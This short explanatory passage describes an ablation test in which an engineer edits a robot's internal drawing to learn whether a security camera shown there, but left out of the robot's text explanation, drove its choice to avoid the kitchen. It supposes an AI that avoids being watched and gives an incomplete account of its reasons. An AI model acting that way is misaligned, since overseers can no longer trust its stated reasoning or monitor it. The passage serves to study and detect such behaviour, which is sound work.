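An engineer can test whether the drawing influences the robot's choice by editing the drawing and leaving the text alone. Suppose the robot chooses the hall over the kitchen, and its drawing of the kitchen shows a puddle and a security camera, while its text mentions only the puddle. The engineer removes the camera from the drawing. If the robot now goes through the kitchen, and removing another object of the same size has no such effect, then the camera in the drawing influenced its choice, and the drawing helped reveal a reason that the text left out. If the robot still takes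 the hall, the camera may not affect its choice, or the robot may be ignoring the drawing and relying on the real camera in view. Repeating the test with the real camera also removed from view would help distinguish the two.
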